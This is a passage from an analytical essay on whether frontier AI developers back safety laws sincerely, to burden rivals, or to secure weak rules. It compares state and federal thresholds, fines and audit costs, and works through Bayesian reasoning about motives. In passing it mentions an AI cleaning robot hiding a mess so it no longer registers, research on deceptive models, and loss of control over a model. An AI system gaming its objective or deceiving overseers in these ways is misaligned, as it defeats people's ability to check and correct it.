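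Customers seem likely to pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI and bear part of the cost when it fails. These companies will pay more for access to safer AI, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. A developer's safety spending is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. But this incentive covers only the harms that the developer's customers pay for, and an engineered epidemic would mostly hurt other people.

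There is also little direct evidence that rivals improved because of Anthropic. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach notes that the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's, but that similar companies under similar regulatory pressure might have written such documents anyway. Dubach also expects rivals to copy Anthropic less as it competes with them for larger contracts. Amodei's story about recruits describes a plausible cause, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

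### Beliefs that came before the business

Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain favorable rules, but its founders almost certainly did not invent the fear for that purpose. In June 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei, then at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five other researchers, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him. The paper used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five kinds of accident that a learning system could cause. The robot might, for instance, knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer registered as one. The paper proposed research, not laws, so it is evidence that Amodei took the risks seriously but not that he thought regulation was the remedy.

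AI developers were also concerned about a race before they earned most of their revenue. In its 2018 charter, published while it was still a nonprofit, OpenAI warned of a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI first, and to help it instead. Askell, who later joined Anthropic, and her colleagues published their paper in 2019, four months after OpenAI created a profit-making arm but before it sold access to its models. They also noted that Microsoft had already asked for regulation of facial recognition, where safeguards might cost a company more than they returned if no law required them.

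Many employees who do research rather than lobbying share these worries. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics objected that the signatories were asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves. One reply is that, in the two-developer game, a developer that is careful alone gets the lowest payoff. But the signatories included Amodei and other executives, and many of the rest probably own shares in their employers, so they had a personal interest in the outcome.

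Statements that embarrass the employer are better evidence of sincerity. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary hostile to the companies, Evan Hubinger publicly supported the warning the next day. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for aligning an AI much more capable than people. He had been studying deceptive models at the company since at least July 2023, when a reporter for Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* sat in on one of his meetings.

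A lobbyist would have been unlikely to choose Hubinger's words, so they are evidence that people inside Anthropic believe what they say about danger. They do not show that this belief determines which bills the company supports. Coxon, who had also worked there, concluded that the company's conduct was reckless.

### A careful company gains when its rivals must pay

In the game, a developer that is already careful gets 1 while its careless rival gets 5. Once the penalty makes the rival careful too, both get 4, so the first developer gains 3 and its rival loses 1. The first developer would support the law just as strongly whether it feared an accident or only wanted its customers back, so its support in the game doesn't show whether it is sincere or trying to raise its rival's costs.

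By 2025, Anthropic already made the disclosures in SB 53, and its main rivals made similar ones, so the law's immediate safety benefit is small. The law mostly protected against developers later cutting back on disclosure, which would matter to a company that expected competition to get worse.

Anthropic has another selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that an incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A rule that raised rivals' costs without making them safer would not reduce this risk, though it would satisfy a company that only wanted to burden its competitors. Some support for regulation can therefore be both self-interested and sincerely about safety.

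### Pressure from investors and suppliers of computing power

A founder may sincerely fear the technology but be unable to act on that fear. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which only large investors and cloud companies can supply. If a developer gives up too much revenue for safety, these backers can provide their money and chips to a less cautious rival instead. The developers that stay at the frontier would then be those that act to maximize profit, whatever their founders believe, and they would lobby for rules that protect their profits.

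Critics often cite the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and the staff, most employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had complained that he was not candid, so the episode is not clear evidence of a clash between safety and profit. But it showed that legal control of a company means little if the staff and computing power can go elsewhere.

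The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has $475 billion in agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. That equals about seven years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it has released a new model, so a long safety delay would be very expensive.

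The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Anthropic has more freedom than these sums suggest. By thezvi's account, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, nearly all the money it had ever raised. The founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. A trust whose members have no claim on the profits is to elect most of the directors. Investors who dislike a safety decision can sell their shares but cannot vote the founders out.

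Under the same structure, outsiders cannot hold the founders to their promises. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. They are also among those who stand to gain most from a high share price. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public.

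Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relays Politico. A company that cared only about profit could have avoided that risk by not taking those positions publicly.

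Investor pressure is a strong reason to distrust a developer's voluntary promises, as the end of Anthropic's pledge to pause suggests, but a weaker reason to distrust its support for a law. When a law makes every developer careful, investors cannot punish one of them by moving to a careless rival. A sincere founder under heavy pressure therefore needs the law more than a founder who faces none. The pressure may still affect which laws the founder can support.

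### Sincere beliefs and convenient conclusions

People can hold a belief honestly and still apply it in ways that suit them. In experiments that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran in the 1990s, students read the same file from a real lawsuit over a road accident and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the injured person guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant. The gap was much smaller among students who learned which side they were on only after reading the file.

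Several of Amodei's judgments are open to this suspicion. He holds that the Race to the Top works best if Anthropic leads the field, though he admits that leading also speeds up the technology. Anyone who runs an AI company would like to believe that its lead makes the world safer. Amodei also preferred the disclosures in SB 53, which Anthropic already made, to the tests in SB 1047.

Some economic theory would encourage the same bias. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. An executive who accepted that result could sincerely believe that fewer competitors would make the world safer, and argue to legislators on those grounds for a rule that also protected the executive's market.

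Amodei has given a reason for his policy preferences that others can check. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for stricter laws later. By June 2026 he considered the evidence clear. He could have stopped at disclosure if he had only wanted comfortable rules, but he asked for binding tests that could keep models, including Anthropic's, off the market.

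But Amodei also decided for himself when the evidence was clear enough. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to attack computer systems had alarmed security experts. Admitting this was awkward for a company that sells AI models, but it also made its models sound impressively capable.

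## The case that the firms want weak rules, and what each reading predicts

A company that wants to avoid strict regulation can gain by supporting a mild law. On this reading, frontier developers back disclosure because it requires little of them and the law may benefit them in other ways. Legislators may decide they have done enough, a federal law may override stricter state laws, or the bill may include protection from lawsuits. A company with this motive need not want to hurt its rivals, and would be content for them to escape strict rules too.

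Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of a strict law that would cost it $2 billion, an expected cost of $600 million. It believes a mild law costing it $50 million would satisfy enough legislators to cut that chance to 20%. Its expected cost would then be $450 million, with $50 million from the mild law and $400 million from the remaining chance of the strict one. Supporting the mild law lowers the developer's expected cost whenever (p₀ − p₁) × S > C, where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a strict law without and with the mild one, S is the cost of the strict law, and C is the cost of the mild one. For a developer that already publishes the required documents, C is close to zero, so even a small drop in the chance of a strict law would make supporting the mild one worthwhile.

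A developer that wants weak rules would oppose even a mild disclosure law if it expected that law to make a strict one more likely, and some industry groups did oppose disclosure. Incident reports may give legislators evidence they lacked, which is how Amodei has defended starting with disclosure. Legislators may also find it easier to amend a law than to write one. California's disclosure law did not stop Illinois from adding audits the next year. A company may still have supported the California law to prevent stricter ones, even though that has not worked very well so far.

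According to a September 2025 survey of the companies' public policy positions, every leading American developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. All except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal law to replace them, and Anthropic mostly opposed rules that went beyond transparency. Anthropic's position has since changed. In 2026, Amodei proposed binding tests and a government power to block releases, which go well beyond transparency. The survey also reported, only as an impression, that the companies were more hostile to regulation in private.

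### Voluntary safety practices as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how a company's safety work could help it avoid binding rules. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished two ways a company can reduce the burden of a law. It can move its conduct out of the law's reach, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or it can work to change the law. Wu thought of the second method mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that technical safety practices can serve the same purpose.

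Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. A developer publishes a framework promising to add certain safeguards if a test finds a certain capability, and presents the tests as rigorous enough to trigger those promises. But when legislators propose making such duties binding, it says the science of testing is too young. It also funds research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and a law less urgent. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

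Those who argue that the firms want weak rules quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had used the same word in 2023, when it urged the government to help mature the tests. Also in 2023, Anthropic assured customers that its safety framework would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its availability.

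The two claims about testing are compatible, though, because a company can act on an imperfect test as a precaution and revise it the following week, while a legislature that writes the test into a statute may need years to correct it. Someone who sincerely wanted good rules could therefore have written Amodei's letter. His request for binding tests in June 2026 makes it less likely that immature science was only an excuse, although a company risks little by asking for a law until someone drafts one. Yew and Judge describe a use that the practices can have whatever the company intended, and they do not claim that the practices fail to protect people.

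AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts two of the industry's responses to oversight. In 2024 developers signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that relied heavily on the industry's expertise. Much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review duties on a narrow class of models. A company that wants weak rules would behave this way, welcoming oversight until it becomes binding. But SB 1047 also contained liability and detailed requirements, so a company could have opposed it because of its drafting. The contrast would be stronger evidence if the same companies had either offered an equally strict binding alternative or refused to.

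### What policy experts say the companies want

In public debate, regulatory capture usually means that established firms use regulation to keep newcomers out, as Stigler described. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it more broadly, counting any policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a weak rule or the absence of a rule can also be capture.

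Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. Wei asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted from it, then showed the interviewees a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. In 15 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which means steering legislators toward some problems and solutions and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in 9.

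Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers were not yet seeking rules to keep out competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic now sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of services a year. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant compared with the expense of billion-dollar training runs. That is still true for companies trying to reach the frontier, but not for those training much cheaper models.

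The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes support regulation. One thought that some companies truly cared about public safety. Another thought that large companies might support a rule for political advantage while a competitor was doing something unpopular. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to copy its existing practices, so that only its competitors would have to spend money to comply. Such a rule would be weak for the company that proposed it but would still raise its rivals' costs.

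Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, citing published reports rather than their interviews. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They chose these experts partly for convenience and invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before any of the American frontier AI laws had passed. They are good evidence that informed outsiders in early 2024 worried more about weak rules than about rules that protect incumbents from competition, but much weaker evidence about what the companies wanted.

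If companies overwhelmed regulators with technical material, their written submissions should contain more of it than other commenters' do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* on 2,664 public comments about 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Written comments alone therefore seem an unlikely route to regulatory capture. Companies may still have influence in private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

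Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large international AI events for influence and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. A company can use the same meeting or press campaign to weaken a rule or to turn it against a rival, so the méthods alone do not show its aim. Tran and colleagues cite a related warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching what a group wanted does not by itself prove capture.

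### What a company might get in exchange for accepting disclosure

Preemption can make a mild disclosure law worth much more to a company than the law's text suggests. Wei and colleagues list poor federal policy that displaces state policies as a possible result of regulatory capture. California could tighten SB 53 after a serious accident, but under a federal ceiling it would have to wait for Congress. Much of the company's gain therefore comes from preventing future state laws. A company may also want a single law for the innocent reason that different state reporting deadlines are a nuisance. If that were its only reason, it would accept a strict national rule as readily as a lenient one.

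A company might also accept disclosure in return for protection from lawsuits, and people outside the companies have argued for exchanges of this kind. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize private bodies to oversee developers who choose to join. Developers certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would gain protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models. Because the bodies would compete for developers, they might be tempted to be lenient, so Ball adds safeguards against this.

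Ball wants to use legal protection to draw developers into closer oversight than they would otherwise accept. Support for a shield is therefore not always a sign that a company wants weak rules. It depends on what the company must do to qualify for the protection, and SB 3444 required much less than Ball proposes.

Companies can also try to move duties onto their customers. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed for regulation of individual uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the company that creates a general-purpose model, for the specialists that adapt it to particular fields, or for both. The creator then decides how safe and how capable to make the model. In a wide range of cases, a weak standard that applies only to the specialists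 leaves the technology less safe than it would be with no standard. One plausible reason is that the creator can cut its safety work if it knows the law will force its customers to do some. Adequate standards for both the creator and the specialists improve safety and performance, because each company has committed in advance to do its part.

This result counts against regulating only the uses of AI, but not against SB 53, because the state disclosure laws apply to the developers themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues more broadly that weak regulation is as bad as none. It calls instead for bans on the worst abuses, testing before and during a system's use, limits on data collection, and stronger antitrust enforcement. The state laws contain little of this. But a weak law is as bad as none only if it does no good or prevents a better one,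 and incident reports may be useful even if nothing stronger follows.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and mixed motives

The bootleggers-and-Baptists story that Andreessen applied to AI executives grew out of something that puzzled the economist Bruce Yandle when he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the late 1970s. He had hoped to teach the regulators some economics, but he found that many of them already knew quite a lot, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he concluded that these companies wanted protection from competition.

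In his example of Sunday closing laws, the Baptists provide a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and the bootleggers spend some of their profits on politics. The two groups do not need to meet or agree on anything besides the laws.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle stressed that bootleggers care more about a law's details than its principle. They would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, although a Baptist might welcome both. Yandle also listed provisions that suggest bootleggers are at work, such as tougher standards for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing producers, and requirements to install a particular technology instead of achieving a particular result. SB 53 does nearly the opposite of the first two, since its heaviest duties fall on the largest established developers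 and it spares smaller ones. A law requiring every developer to use a test that one company had designed would be much more suspicious.

The theory also explains why a company might prefer a statute to lawsuits. In the environmental cases Yandle discusses, judges were unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down, while federal rules set uniform standards that favored existing plants. Environmental groups also liked federal rules, because lobbying Congress was easier than lobbying fifty state governments. The same alliance has not fully formed around AI, because some safety groups object to preemption, which a bootlegger would value most.

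A company can have both motives. Yandle's later article describes how, in 1998, Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, credited public pressure, while Shell's chairman spoke of promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, such as India and China. Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal, so limits on emissions would help Shell sell it. Shell's managers may have worried about the climate, wanted to sell more gas, or both, and leaving the coalition would have served either purpose.

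Different people within a frontier developer may also have different motives. Researchers who fear the technology may persuade the company to endorse a safety bill, and its lawyers and lobbyists may then negotiate the threshold, the deadlines and the liability clause. The endorsement can be sincere even if the amendments the company proposes mainly protect revenue. Asking why a company wants a particular clause is therefore more useful than looking for one motive behind everything it does.

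### What each reading predicts

The table describes three imaginary companies, each with a single motive. It uses clauses and actions that an outsider could, at least sometimes, observe.

| Evidence | A company that wants market protection | A company that sincerely wants safety | A company that wants weak rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small firms | Opposes them or asks for low thresholds | Accepts them if small firms' models pose little danger | Accepts them and may seek one for itself |
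| Liability | Wants a shield tied to a duty that small rivals cannot afford | Accepts liability for harm it could have prevented | Wants a shield in return for as little as possible |
| Preemption | Supports it if the federal rule burdens rivals more than state rules do | Supports it only if the federal rule protects the public at least as well | Supports it even if the federal rule is weak or missing |
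| Penalties | Accepts flat fines that would ruin small rivals | Wants fines large enough to deter large companies, including itself | Wants small fines and time to correct violations |
| Rules that bind the supporter hardest | Opposes them | Accepts them if they reduce the danger | Opposes them |
| Private drafts compared with public statements | Asks in private for wider coverage or costlier duties | Asks for much the same in both | Asks in private for looser duties |
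| Voluntary costs | Pays them if it expects rivals to pay more | Pays some without a law, as far as competition allows | Pays little beyond what improves its image |

A company's position on exemptions for small firms mainly helps test the charge of market protection. A company trying to burden startups would oppose a generous exemption, while one that wanted safety or weak rules could accept it. The size of the exemption also matters, because a company might agree to exempt tiny startups and still want the law to cover its closest challengers.

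Support for a liability shield is evidence against a sincere concern for safety, particularly when the company must do little to earn the shield. It is weaker evidence for distinguishing market protection from a wish for weak rules, since a company with either motive would like to avoid lawsuits. What the company must do to earn the shield can help distinguish these two motives. An expensive audit that every developer must buy suggests market protection, while a short document that the company already publishes suggests a wish for weak rules.

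Private drafts may be the best evidence, because all three companies would write them differently and none would be writing for the public. This is why the alleged computing threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill matters. But such drafts often reach the public through a company's opponents, who may release only the most damaging clause.

Voluntary costs are harder to interpret, because a sincere developer in a close race may also refuse to slow down alone.

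### How a finding should change the odds

A finding is evidence for one reading over another only if it is more likely under that reading. All three imaginary companies might endorse a disclosure bill that required little more than they already disclosed, so the endorsement is almost useless for telling them apart, and ten more endorsements of similar bills would hardly help.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. To compare market protection with sincere safety:

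new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding under market protection ÷ probability of the finding under sincere safety)

Suppose a legislator starts with even odds that a company supports a bill for market protection rather than safety. A leaked draft then shows that the company privately asked for a lower threshold, which would bring smaller rivals under the law. The legislator thinks a company seeking market protection would do this 40% of the time and one sincerely concerned about safety 20% of the time. The request is twice as likely if the company wants market protection, so the odds become 2 to 1, a 67% chance that market protection is the motive.

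The legislator next learns that the company supported a rule that would restrict it more than any rival. A company seeking market protection might do this 30% of the time, and one sincerely concerned about safety 60% of the time. Because the finding is twice as likely if the company is sincere, it halves the odds of market protection, returning them to 1 to 1. The legislator would have put the probability of market protection at 67% after hearing only about the leaked draft from a critic, or at 33% after hearing only the second finding from a company spokesman.

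The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on what the legislator already knows. Two speeches in which an executive makes the same promise are closer to one finding than to two, and so are five newspaper articles about one leaked draft.

A finding can make one of the three readings less likely without helping to choose between the other two. Suppose the legislator gives each reading a one-third chance and then learns that the company supported a liability shield. If that support is 60% likely under both market protection and weak rules, but 20% likely under sincere safety, the chance of sincere safety falls to about 14% and the other two rise to about 43% each.

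Mixed motives can be added as a third reading, alongside market protection and sincere safety. Assume that a company with mixed motives would produce the leaked draft 40% of the time and support the rule that bound it hardest 60% of the time. If the three readings start out equally likely, the two findings together leave mixed motives at 50% and the other two at 25% each. This result depends on fixing the percentages before looking at the record, because anyone who adjusts them afterward can make mixed motives fit whatever a company does.

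## What disclosure and audits cost large and small developers

The market-protection argument holds only if the rules burden a leading developer's rivals more, relative to their size, than the leader itself. The statutes specify who must comply, but the cost of complying is harder to establish, partly because the heaviest duties have not yet begun.

### Duties by size of developer

All four measures apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so most AI companies have no duties under any of them. Among the companies covered, larger ones have more duties. Under SB 53, a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds as a way to reach the largest developers without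 burdening smaller ones. SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three tiers instead of two and counts spending as well as revenue, adding up both over the previous 36 months.

| Developer of a model above 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (not passed) |
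|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Up to $500 million in revenue last year: short report with each model; incident reports within 15 days | Same revenue line and similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | Same revenue line and similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | No revenue floor: report with each model; incident reports |
| Large | Above $500 million: also a safety framework and risk summaries for the state | Also a framework and a filing on who owns the company | Also a framework, an ownership filing and, from January 1, 2028, a yearly audit | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months: also a framework, registration and a yearly audit |
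| Very large | No separate tier | No separate tier | No separate tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months: also a licensed verifier |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |

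The deadlines and fines for the state laws come from the Future of Privacy Forum, and the date of the Illinois audits comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, compares the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

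California requires little of a smaller developer. Its report on a new model must give the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. One employee could probably write that in a day, and the developer can include it in the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. The developer must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish employees who warn of dangers.

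California counts stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The federal bill would count both even if nobody was hurt, so a small developer would have to watch its systems more closely and report incidents more often. Under the bill's emergency powers, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's model, whatever the developer's size, on finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The fine for defying such an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

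A large developer in California must write a framework that covers ten topics, review it every year, and explain any major change within 30 days. By default, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final amendments.

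Those amendments spared companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties, but they also made the law cheaper for the largest companies. California's rules are cheap partly because nobody has to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

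### Which companies fall in each tier

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, and Brookings also thought no model had yet passed 10^26 operations, which conflicts with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing used in training. All five companies would almost certainly fall in the top federal tier too, as would xAI, since its parent, SpaceX, counts as an affiliate.

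The federal definition of an affiliate may need correcting. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers direct and indirect control. Read literally, the federal bill could leave out the revenue of a parent company that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it would matter to a young company bought by a much larger one.

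The federal revenue threshold for a yearly audit is more than $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, which is far lower than the state threshold. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI is small under every state law, but the federal bill would require it to have a framework and an audit. A developer that earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million on AI would be large under the state laws but in the lowest federal tier.

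Several young companies have enough money to approach these thresholds. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in 2025. Either could spend $1 billion within three years. It would then enter the federal audit tier if it also had fairly modest sales and had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders often cannot tell which ones have crossed the computing threshold.

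Developers must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold to enter the higher federal tiers, so a company with no sales stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling anything. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but considers this a loophole. He notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion and still avoid the top tier, and he would make meeting either threshold enough.

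These thresholds would be a poor way for leading developers to hold back their best-funded challengers. A challenger pays least while it is raising money and training its first models, when an extra cost would be most likely to stop it. The federal audit could still burden a company that has started selling but is far from making a profit.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

The best-known official estimates concern a different law, the EU AI Act. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk AI system, costing about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies estimated the cost of each duty from the working time it would take. It put the cost of setting up a quality management system at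 €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none, and the yearly upkeep at about €71,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, used figures from the same study to argue that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies replied that the think tank had misread their figures. The highest overhead in their study, 17% of the investment, applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and the duties covered only high-risk systems.

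These estimates are a poor guide to the price of a frontier audit. The European law's "high-risk" category mostly covers uses such as screening job applicants, and the Commission's average system cost far less than one frontier training run. But the quality management system illustrates the critics' point, because a company must set one up before it sells anything, and a small supplier spreads the cost over fewer sales. Legislative fiscal analyses are even less helpful, since they mainly cover a bill's cost to the government.

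An audit might cost a developer roughly $5 million. This assumes that ten specialists work 1,000 hours each at $400 an hour, which comes to $4 million, and that the developer spends another $1 million on its own staff's work to find records, answer questions and correct mistakes. These figures are guesses, and the total could easily be several times too high or too low.

The cost of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor has to judge. King compares a compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see whether it is complete and on topic, and a full assessment to judging whether its argument is sound. For the very largest developers, licensed verifiers would have to report on a full assessment every six months.

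### A $5 million audit at three sizes

Suppose three developers each pay $5 million a year for an audit. The largest earns $65 billion a year, close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026.

| Yearly revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | About 0.008% | Must pay | Must pay, and must also retain a verifier |
| $500 million | 1% | Exempt at exactly $500 million; must pay above it | Must pay if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years |
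| $50 million | 10% | Exempt | Must pay if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years |

Without exemptions, the smallest developer would spend 1,300 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest. The audit would probably cost a bigger company more, because it has more models, staff and records to inspect. But even $50 million would be under 0.08% of the largest developer's revenue.

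The exemptions change this result most under state law. California and New York require no audits. In Illinois, the developer with $50 million in revenue is exempt, so its audit cost falls from 10% of revenue to zero, while the leader still pays. The state laws therefore raise the leader's costs and leave those of rivals with revenue below $500 million almost unchanged, which is the opposite of what the market-protection theory requires. Companies just above $500 million pay the largest share of revenue, about 1%.

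Under the federal bill, a $5 million audit could still cost a developer with $50 million in sales 10% of its revenue. But revenue is a misleading measure for a company funded mainly by investors. To qualify as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or an average of $333 million a year. The audit would add 1.5% to that budget, and investors who had agreed to fund it would probably not withdraw over another $5 million.

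Supporters of the rules similarly argue that the audit costs little compared with a training run. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The audit would cost less than 4% of that, and an even smaller share of the whole budget, which also covers salaries, failed experiments and serving customers.

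This reply will weaken if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, the same training run would cost about $23 million after five years, and a $5 million audit would equal about a fifth of that. Smaller companies would then reach the threshold, which only well-funded ones can reach today.

### Thresholds that may change

Critics reply that legislators can later remove an exemption. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the decisions California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. The EU AI Act also gives the concern some basis. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, and that European officials can also designate models below it. With the chip and rental price assumed above, a run of 10^25 operations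 would cost about $14 million, and a $5 million audit would add more than a third to that.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lets an official lower the thresholds without new legislation. The California legislature removed the attorney general's power to redefine who is subject to SB 53. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. Under the federal bill, a Commerce Department official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to consider raising them at least every two years.

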